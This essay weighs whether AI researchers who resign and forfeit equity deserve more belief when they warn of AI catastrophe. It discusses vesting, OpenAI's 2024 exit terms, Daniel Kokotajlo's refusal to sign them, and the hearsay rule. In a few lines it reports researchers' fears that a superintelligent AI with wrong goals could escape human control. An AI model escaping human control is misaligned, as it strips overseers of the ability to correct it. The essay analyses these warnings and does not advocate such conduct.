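# Do Costly Resignations Make AI Risk Warnings More Believable?

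## Departing AI researchers and why their sacrifice might persuade

Since 2024, researchers have resigned from the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and warned publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Some of them lost money by leaving. The best-known recent case is Jacob Coxon, who quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry is "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before he would have earned any shares in the company. Some journalists treated the lost shares as a reason to take him seriously. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argued that this fear becomes a little harder to dismiss each time someone gives up real money to voice it.

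That argument conflates two claims. The first is that listeners should give a warning more credence when the speaker has sacrificed something to deliver it. The second is that listeners actually do so. Either could be true without the other, since audiences can ignore good evidence and can also be persuaded by a gesture that is no evidence at all.

### The companies and the danger

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, compete with Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared that the company, under its chief executive Sam Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They set up their own firm in 2021 under Dario Amodei. When Anthropic first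 sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They could hardly have counted on that in 2021, but their history shows that people who leave an AI company on principle don't necessarily end up poorer.

Most of the warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Bilal Chughtai, who announced in September 2026 that he had left Google DeepMind, wrote that "AI has the potential to kill us all". According to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*, he argues that companies may soon build superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at virtually everything. He says researchers have only rudimentary methods for alignment, the work of making a system reliably pursue what people want, and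 that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could escape human control. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In a post reproduced in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, he added that he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

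Such fears are not limited to people who resign. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. These figures are four years old and reflect opinions about the future that nobody can yet check.

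The press groups these resignations with some that had other or unstated causes. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say why he was leaving. A listener therefore has to establish what a departing researcher claimed before asking how far to believe them.

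The main cases cluster in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Gretchen Krueger, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. In 2026, Sharma left Anthropic in February, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, and Coxon's and Chughtai's announcements followed in September. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* adds Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but OpenAI fired them, in disputed circumstances. People who are fired can lose as much as people who resign, but their loss is weaker evidence of what they believe because they did not choose it.

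### What a departing employee can lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights whose value rises and falls with the company's. Start-up employees usually accept a relatively low starting salary for the chance that their equity will one day be worth millions, according to Business Insider. The most common form of equity at Anthropic is the stock option, a right to buy a share at a fixed price. At the end of September 2026, the average fixed price on Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.91, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Seven weeks later the company sold its shares to the public at $83, making an average option worth about $80 before tax. For years, OpenAI instead granted "profit participation units", which employees could sell only when the company organised a sale.

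Employees earn this equity gradually through a process called vesting, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI Is Abandoning Vesting Cliffs in the Race for AI Talent* explains for general readers. Employees who resign can normally keep their vested equity, but they forfeit the unvested remainder. Holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. Staff who resigned that day would have lost their share of the other $46 billion or so.

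Many companies also impose a "cliff", an initial period, usually twelve months, in which no equity vests. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*, 2025). The purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's cliff was six months, and he had worked there for four. Under OpenAI's new rule, a researcher who resigned after four months would probably have left with some equity. The size of a sacrifice therefore depends on company policy as well as personal resolve.

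Employees of a private company cannot readily turn vested equity into cash because the shares have no open market. They usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which a buyer purchases shares at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the company's filing that selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of stock at roughly $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the November offer price. When the company went public, employees could sell only 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and another 35 percent after it published its next results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most of them have to set the number of shares, the price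 and the date of each sale well in advance.

A researcher can leave an AI company, criticise it, and still hold a fortune that depends on its share price. The research firm Sacra estimates from a model that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, but Reuters could not verify the number. Press accounts often blur the distinction between holding vested stock and having sold it. Mills wrote that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so "presumably" after their stock had vested. NDTV's retelling changed this guess into a statement that most of them had "cashed out their stock first".

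A departing employee may also have to weigh the exit agreement, a contract the company asks people to sign as they leave, which may include a promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement). In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI employees who refused to sign such a promise, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned; Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog. A California employment lawyer called threats of that kind "egregious and unusual". OpenAI said it had never carried one out, and withdrew the terms. If former employees could lose a fortune by criticising the company, the fact that few do so is poor evidence that few have criticisms.

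### Two reasons to trust a speaker who pays

Suppose a shop assistant who earns commission tells a customer that the cheaper kettle is just as good as the expensive one. The customer has reason to believe it, because the assistant would have earned more by recommending the expensive one. This is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that puts the speaker at a disadvantage, so self-interest does not explain why they made it. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) draws on the work of Harold Kelley, who proposed that people look for the cause of what a speaker says. If they find a motive or an outside pressure that would have produced the statement anyway, they think it less likely that the facts produced it. If the known motives and pressures all push the other way, they conclude that the facts must have been compelling.

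The second reason concerns costly signals, which are acts that reveal a quality in a person because people without it would lose too much by doing the same. Anybody selling a used car can say that it runs perfectly. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. If the seller adds a two-year guarantee, however, buyers can infer something about the car, because the guarantee is a small expense to the owner of a sound car and a ruinous one to the owner of a car about to break down.

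A sacrifice is an informative signal only if it is harder to make for people who lack the quality being signalled than for people who have it. A resignation is therefore evidence of sincere alarm about AI only if someone without that alarm would have stayed for the money. This is often unclear, because people also leave jobs after quarrelling with a manager, to rest or to take a better offer, and forfeited shares may be a minor loss to someone already wealthy. Sharma, for example, left to write and to study poetry, which a person could do with or without deep alarm about AI.

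A researcher may supply one of these reasons for trust without the other. Someone who forfeits a large grant of shares and then founds a rival company has made a costly sacrifice, but now has an interest in criticizing the old employer. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, publicly endorsed much of Coxon's warning while remaining in their jobs, so neither gave up equity by resigning. But they told the public that their industry's product might cause human extinction when their employer was preparing to sell its shares. It is hard to tell whether that ran against their interest, because warning about a technology's dangers also advertises its power.

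### Sincere, informed, right and believed

Wood's thesis distinguishes two reasons listeners may distrust a speaker. Reporting bias is the suspicion that a speaker knows the truth but has reasons not to say it. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that a speaker is sincere but has a slanted view of the facts. Wood illustrates both with an experiment she had run with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read a campaign speech by a mayoral candidate, who argued that a small town's main employer should make major changes to its waste disposal to protect a river. When they learned that his audience already favoured the environment, they suspected him of saying what it wanted to hear and rated him insincere. When they learned instead that he had earlier worked with environmental interests, they believed he meant what he said. He was still less persuasive than a candidate with an industrial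 background who gave the same speech, because participants thought his past had distorted his view of the problem.

A costly resignation reduces the suspicion of reporting bias. An employee who depends on the company for salary and shares has reasons to play down its dangers, or perhaps to play them up if investors take danger as a sign of power, and leaving removes many of those reasons. Resigning does much less to reduce the suspicion of knowledge bias. A researcher who has spent years among colleagues who talk about extinction may have absorbed an exaggerated view of the risk, and would give up the shares as readily as someone whose view is accurate. Facing a heavy loss might make a person check the argument again before resigning, but people check arguments using the information and friends they already have, so they may repeat their earlier mistakes.

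Judging a departing researcher's warning means asking separately whether the speaker is sincere and whether the speaker is well informed. A sacrifice bears most directly on sincerity, although people who sacrifice nothing may be equally sincere. How well informed the speaker is depends on what they worked on, for how long, and what they had access to. Someone who trained models for three years can describe how a company makes decisions, but may be no better than an outsider at predicting how fast AI will improve over the next ten years.

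A sincere warning can still be wrong, since sincere and well-informed people disagree about AI and cannot all be correct. How far sincerity supports a statement also depends on what the statement claims. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* quotes a post in which Turner supported Coxon by writing that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet". A former insider is well placed to know what researchers believe, so a listener mostly needs him to be honest about it. To judge whether the technology really could kill everyone, the listener needs the researchers' reasons as well as their good faith. Events will not quickly settle every version of that claim. For example, if humanity survives the next decade, that will not show that Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10 percent was wrong.

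Attention is a poor guide to whether audiences believe the warning. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views within about a day, but that count includes people who scoffed. Wood also predicted in her thesis that listeners will resist a position very far from their own and attribute it to bias rather than the facts, even if the speaker's known leanings pointed the other way. A listener who finds the idea of extinction by AI absurd may respond similarly to a costly resignation, and decide that the researcher is honest but badly mistaken.

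## Working out what a departing employee gave up

Press reports usually give the cost of a resignation as the value of the equity the person left behind. To judge that person's credibility, a listener needs to know how much the person expected to lose when they decided to resign, and how much they would have had left. One employee may forfeit millions in shares they had not yet earned, while another may risk a smaller amount that is nearly everything they own.

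### From a headline figure to a real loss

Losing vested equity is like handing back past salary, while losing unvested equity is like missing out on next year's. Unvested equity still counts, but as lost future pay, so the listener has to subtract what the person later earns elsewhere. A researcher who forfeits $1 million of unvested shares has lost very little if they join a rival on similar terms, but has lost most of that amount if they move to a charity on a modest salary.

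Vested shares may also be worth less than their stated value, because the owner often cannot sell them. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who had left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 in shares. He could not legally sell them until the company went public and a further "lockup" period passed, and he thought the price could plausibly halve by then. Ho left to start a company selling training data to AI labs, but a researcher who left and warned of catastrophe would have faced the same restriction.

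*OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI makes staff wait two years before they can sell their stock, and that in October 2025 more than 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of it in a single day, an average of about $11 million each. Anyone who sold then and resigned afterwards would have had cash, which is much harder for the company to threaten than unsold stock.

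If a company threatened to take away vested shares, the listener also has to judge how likely it was to carry out the threat. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million is a smaller sacrifice than losing it for certain.

Legal exposure and career damage are harder to quantify. A former employer may sue a critic, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against. Other AI companies may hesitate to hire someone who has publicly attacked one of them, but the career damage depends on where the person wants to work next. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Kokotajlo's departure, started by the user simeon_c, one commenter argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety. Refusing to sign helps the career of someone who wants to work with people who hold that view.

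The listener has to value what the departing employee gave up as the employee saw it when deciding to leave. Facts that came out later can show more accurately what the employee lost, but they did not affect that decision.

### The OpenAI exit papers

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made OpenAI's exit terms public on 17 May 2024. Besides threatening vested equity, the terms banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to the passage Willison quotes.

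Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement.

Four days later Vox published leaked documents that made his account harder to accept. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity. Those documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his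 team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

A signature does not prove that Altman had read the clauses. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so he may have had his own motives for making the allegation.

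An estimate of what departing employees gave up depends more on what OpenAI told them as they left than on what Altman knew. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees gave in to the pressure and signed.

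After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, writing that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but had no practical way to turn it into cash, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never clawed anything back. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked. But Fortune (2024) reports that earlier sales penalised former employees who had joined competitors.

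On 23 May OpenAI backed down and told former employees in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". It also said it would release them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

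After the reversal, it was still unclear at first who could sell their units. CNBC (2024) reported that in late May one former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back. In June the company told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual sales. So for some weeks after the apology, a former employee with vested units still had a financial reason to keep quiet.

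### What Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and refused to sign the exit papers. Resigning cost him his salary and any units that had not yet vested. By refusing to sign, he also risked his vested units, which he could have protected by promising never to criticise the company.

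He valued the vested units at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. They made up the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to forfeit all of them. In the simeon_c thread, he put the loss at about 85 percent of his family's net worth "at least". When another user asked what he meant, he confirmed that his family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up.

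Kokotajlo's two estimates are consistent. If $1.7 million was 85 percent of the total, the family would have had about $2 million with the units and $300,000 without them. TIME puts the equity alone at about $2 million. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the units.

In return he kept the freedom to criticise OpenAI later, although the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined still applied. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, or whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

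He probably kept the equity too, because OpenAI's memo applied to people who had not signed, which would include him. The New York Times report, published the following month, does not specify what happened to his units.

### Weighing the loss against a person's wealth

Losing $1.7 million would have mattered much less to a richer colleague. One way to express the difference is to use the logarithm of wealth. If a person has wealth W and loses an amount L, the weight of the loss is

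ln(W / (W − L))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends only on the proportion of wealth lost.

| Wealth before | Loss | Wealth after | Weight of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.7 million | $0.3 million | 1.90 |
| $20 million | $1.7 million | $18.3 million | 0.089 |

By this measure, the loss is about 21 times as heavy for the first person as for the second. To bear an equally heavy loss, the person with $20 million would have to give up $17 million. Altman is a more extreme case. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth $3.1 billion, so owning no equity in OpenAI and making $76,001 in 2024 may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks. For him, $1.7 million would be less than a thousandth of his wealth.

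This measure treats equal proportional losses as equally painful, so falling from $2 million to $1 million is as bad as falling from $20 million to $10 million. This convention is convenient but will not fit everyone. A person who lives cheaply, or who had planned to give the money away, may mind the loss less than the formula implies.

It also counts only what people already own. Kokotajlo was 31, with most of his working life ahead of him, and he wrote in the LessWrong thread that his family was doing fine. If both people in the table could expect to earn another $3 million, adding that to their wealth would cut the ratio from 21 to about 5. The loss is still clearly heavier for the poorer person, but how much heavier depends a great deal on what the listener counts as wealth.

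Finally, the table treats the loss as certain. A rough correction is to multiply the weight by how likely the person thought they were to lose the money. If Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss had a weight of 0.95, more than ten times that of the richer person's certain loss. The two weights would be equal if he put the chance at about 5 percent.

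### When the expected loss never comes

Kokotajlo seems to have lost none of his vested equity, but his refusal is still evidence of what he was prepared to lose in April 2024. OpenAI's change of policy in May does not weaken that evidence. Similarly, somebody who guarantees a friend's loan shows trust when they sign, even if the friend later repays it in full.

Kokotajlo wrote of "the equity I gave up" as though it were already gone, which suggests that he didn't expect to keep it. The secrecy clause would also have made it hard for him to find out how OpenAI had treated anyone else who refused to sign. He may still have expected the company to back down, perhaps because he guessed, as one commenter on LessWrong did, that an attempt to take vested equity from people who refused would probably fail in court.

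Altman's assurance that OpenAI never clawed anything back is weak evidence that the risk was small. Most departing employees signed, so the company had no need to carry out its threat against them. Even without cancelling any units, OpenAI could have shut Kokotajlo out of its share sales, as it threatened to do to another former employee.

Kokotajlo's forecasts also make it harder to work out how much he gave up. He told the New York Times that he saw a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do anything a human can, by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone who believes this may care less about saving for old age, and so find the shares easier to give up. But he also had reason to expect shares in a leading AI company to rise sharply in the meantime.

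Few listeners will hear this much detail. They will assume Kokotajlo lost the money if they hear only that he gave up $2 million, and may assume he risked nothing if told only that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. TIME avoids both mistakes by writing that his refusal "would have cost him" the equity. A fuller account would add that he expected to lose it when he refused, and that OpenAI withdrew the threat weeks later.

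The date of a departure matters for the same reason. A person who refused to sign in April 2024 risked losing vested equity. A former employee who criticised OpenAI a year later, after it had dropped the threat and promised equal access to share sales, risked much less, even if the criticism was the same.

### Mistakes that distort the price

The easiest mistake is to count unvested shares as wealth. A researcher might own $500,000 and resign just before her first $5 million of shares vests. Treating the shares as hers gives the loss a weight of 2.4, higher than Kokotajlo's, but she owns $500,000 both before and after she resigns. She has lost the chance to earn $5 million by staying, which may be a very large sacrifice, but the listener should compare it with what she can earn elsewhere. People can also mistake vested equity for unvested. One LessWrong commenter initially assumed that Kokotajlo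 must have been describing unvested equity, because companies so rarely threaten to take away vested equity, and later corrected himself.

Another mistake is to overlook shares from an earlier employer. Coxon's Anthropic shares had not vested, but according to Mills he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Founders can be in the same position. When OpenAI organised a share sale in late 2024, Fortune noted that Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic executives might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned. Holdings like these belong in W. If Kokotajlo's family had also owned $2 million of shares in a previous employer, losing $1.7 million would have had a weight of 0.55 instead of 1.90.

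A dismissal is also not a sacrifice, however much the employee loses, because the employee did not choose it. Under the 2023 incorporation documents, OpenAI could have cancelled the vested equity of someone it fired, while an employee who resigned and signed the exit papers would have kept theirs. A fired employee could still make a sacrifice by turning down money offered in exchange for silence, and a listener should then count only that money.

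## Checking whether the warning runs against the speaker's interest

Coxon lost his unvested Anthropic shares by resigning, and he would have lost them even if he had left without posting a warning. The warning itself may have put off future employers, but it also brought him an audience of millions. To judge whether it ran against his interest, a listener has to weigh what he stood to gain or lose by posting it, without counting the forfeited shares.

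Kokotajlo's case is unusual because OpenAI's exit terms tied his loss to criticising the company as well as to leaving it. But he accepted that loss to stay free to criticise OpenAI in general, rather than to give any particular warning.

### How courts treat a self-damaging statement

US courts face a similar problem with hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Judges usually exclude hearsay because the speaker was not under oath and cannot be cross-examined. Under *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may make an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances, property or legal position when it was made that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court,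 explains that in a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs corroborating circumstances.

Checking whether a statement runs against the speaker's interest is difficult because people rarely confess in a single sentence. In *Williamson v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994, a sheriff's deputy stopped Reginald Harris in a rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in two suitcases. Harris admitted that he was transporting the drugs, but told a federal agent that they belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial judge let the agent repeat his account in court, and the jury convicted Williamson.

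The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that the exception covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker, and that these don't make the remarks around them more credible. By admitting that he knew about the cocaine, Harris gave up his only possible defence, so a judge could allow that remark. Naming Williamson did Harris little harm and may have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders. Justice O'Connor wrote that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, especially when the truth is persuasive because it incriminates the speaker. Harris had done this himself, and later admitted making up a Cuban supplier and a delivery to a dumpster.

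The justices disagreed about how far to take this. Four would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the drugs and his admissions added little to what they knew. Three others would have allowed some neutral remarks made alongside a confession. North Carolina similarly admits accompanying remarks that are "integral" to the damaging one, according to the UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest*.

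Context can also make a seemingly damaging statement serve the speaker's interest. A legal text on vLex, a database for lawyers, gives the example of someone who admits owing $500. That admission normally costs the speaker money, but it saves them money if the creditor is claiming $1,000. Similarly, a departing researcher who confesses to having spoken up too late may be trying to avoid a more serious accusation.

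A listener can borrow the Court's reasoning without being as strict. A judge who excludes a remark keeps it from the jury, but a listener can still consider a claim that did not go against the speaker's interest and weigh it as they would anyone else's. Departing researchers, unlike Harris, are also usually available to answer questions.

### A resignation letter, claim by claim

Coxon's thread combines facts about himself with accusations, forecasts and proposals, as such letters often do. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes the thread's opening in English, and Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a long Turkish translation.

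He begins by announcing his resignation and saying that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Other people can check this, so readers hardly need to rely on his honesty. This work history presents him as an expert, but it also makes him one of the people he is about to accuse. The justices in *Williamson* discussed a similar remark, "Sam and I went to Joe's house", which sounds harmless but hurts the speaker if it links them to Sam and Joe's conspiracy.

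Coxon then accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly, which could lose him job offers and lead to legal trouble. He has no stake left in Anthropic but still holds OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if people believed him and OpenAI's value fell. This cost is real but probably small, because a single post is unlikely to move the price much.

He also claims that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press and admit their fears in private. A person who repeats what colleagues say privately can lose friends and references. But repeating it also draws attention to other people's conduct, as Harris did when he named Williamson.

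His forecast that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight does not run against his interest. If anything, it is good news for holders of OpenAI equity. The forecast may be right, but readers should give it the same weight as if it came from an equally well-informed researcher who had lost nothing.

Coxon speaks most clearly against his own interest when he says that preventing a global race may require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A ban would reduce demand for pretraining researchers and probably lower OpenAI's value. But Coxon had moved into safety research a week before he resigned, and a ban might increase demand for that work.

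A speaker can also say things that weaken their own argument. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Someone who only wanted to hurt the company would have left that out, so a listener has good reason to believe the statement.

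### What people can gain by leaving

The largest rewards have gone to people who founded rival companies. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell roughly $260 million of stock when the company went public and would keep more than $18 billion. According to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, they have pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, which would still leave each with more than $3.5 billion. They also arranged to control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

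A founder who left OpenAI and now claims that his company handles a dangerous technology more responsibly than its rivals is speaking in his own interest, whatever he gave up in 2021. Listeners should take that interest into account, though it does not show that he left to get rich.

Sutskever has twice left a powerful employer. He confirmed in court that he turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI when it was new, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). His OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by May 2026, though the move must have looked like a large sacrifice when he made it. After leaving OpenAI in May 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to develop advanced AI safely. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes'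 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that the chipmaker took a substantial stake in July 2026, when Safe Superintelligence still had no product. A founder who promises safety can attract money and staff by persuading people that existing companies are unsafe.

A forecast can also attract investors directly. In June 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay arguing that governments, businesses and investors underestimated how quickly AI would transform the economy. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) describes the essay as the rationale for the hedge fund he started that year, with early backing from the founders of the payments company Stripe.

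The fund grew from $100 million to roughly $30 billion, then fell to about $8 billion in July 2026 when AI stocks dropped and a lender demanded its money back, according to Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) gives a lower peak of more than $20 billion. By 19 November the fund managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with investors. The size of his bet suggests that he believes his forecast, but he would have had reason to publish it even if he doubted it.

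Other people take paid work on the danger they warned about. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying publicly that it had let safety take second place to new products, and joined Anthropic. By November 2025 he was leading its alignment science team, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI progress. Both jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously, so both men have some interest in keeping public attention on it. This is only a weak reason to distrust them, since someone who sincerely feared the danger would also look for this kind of work.

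The federal hearsay rule covers money, property and legal exposure, but New Jersey's version also covers a speaker's "social interest", as the New Jersey Courts explain. Social standing may matter more than money to some departing researchers. After his thread, Coxon gave interviews to Wired, Axios and CBS News, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him. So did Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI and puts the risk of extinction at 70 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. To judge whether a warning runs against the speaker's social interest, a listener needs to know whose respect the speaker cares about. A researcher whose friends all fear extinction may gain more respect by issuing a warning than by keeping quiet, while one whose friends find the idea absurd would lose respect.

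Someone who owns shares in a former employer loses money if the company does badly, which makes their criticism of it more credible. But they profit if investors believe AI will soon be enormously powerful, so their forecasts to that effect are less credible.

Someone near the end of a career has less to lose and less to gain by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75, telling the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Most people that age have already retired, whereas Coxon was 27 and had decades of earnings ahead of him. Hinton's departure is therefore weak evidence of alarm. But he also said that part of him regretted his life's work, which put at risk the reputation he had built on it. His reputation survived, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year.

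### Whether extinction warnings are marketing

Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising for AI companies, even if no one is lying. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is immensely powerful, which may appeal to customers and investors. Public fear may also lead to regulations that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI progress, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. Employees who hear about the danger every day may sincerely keep repeating the message after they leave, and it still benefits the company.

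Anthropic's share sale offers some support for this view. About ten weeks after Coxon's thread, investors paid more than the planned $70 to $78 a share, so the warnings evidently did not deter them. But Anthropic's growth gave them a simpler reason to buy. Business Today reports that its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.58 billion in all of 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors also worried about a regulatory crackdown and growing public hostility to AI. Extinction warnings could make both more likely. Amodei's pitch was much milder than Coxon's thread. In the company's video for investors, quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), he spoke of an "age of miracles" and said that Anthropic must manage the risks carefully.

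OpenAI's plans are evidence against the marketing theory, because safety fears may have delayed a share sale expected to raise at least $60 billion. Within days of Coxon's thread, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 and gave concerns about AI safety as the main reason, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). The newspaper acknowledges that OpenAI may have been planning a delay anyway.

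The objection is weaker still when the speaker is a former employee without shares. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from boosting Anthropic's valuation. That is a good answer to the suspicion that he was promoting his own Anthropic shares, but it does not address his OpenAI equity or the attention he received. It also doesn't settle whether his warning helped Anthropic, since people can unintentionally advertise a company they have no stake in.

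The content of his warning is harder to explain as marketing. Coxon named two companies as irresponsible and suggested that a ban on improving models might be necessary. Such a ban would threaten the growth their investors are paying for, whereas a general statement that AI could kill everyone might make the whole industry sound impressive. His claim that executives tone down their fears in public, if true, also counts against the marketing theory, because they would have no commercial reason to hide a fear that helped them sell.

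### A short checklist

A listener can apply the courts' approach to a departing researcher's claims in four steps.

1. Pick a single claim, and set aside what the speaker gave up by resigning.
2. Find out what the speaker owned on the day they made the claim, what work they did or wanted, and whose respect they valued.
3. Work out how each of those would change if people believed the claim, compared with the speaker saying nothing.
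4. Call the claim "against interest" if the speaker would be clearly worse off and "with interest" if they would be clearly better off. Call it "mixed" if there are substantial gains and losses, or if they are too uncertain to compare.

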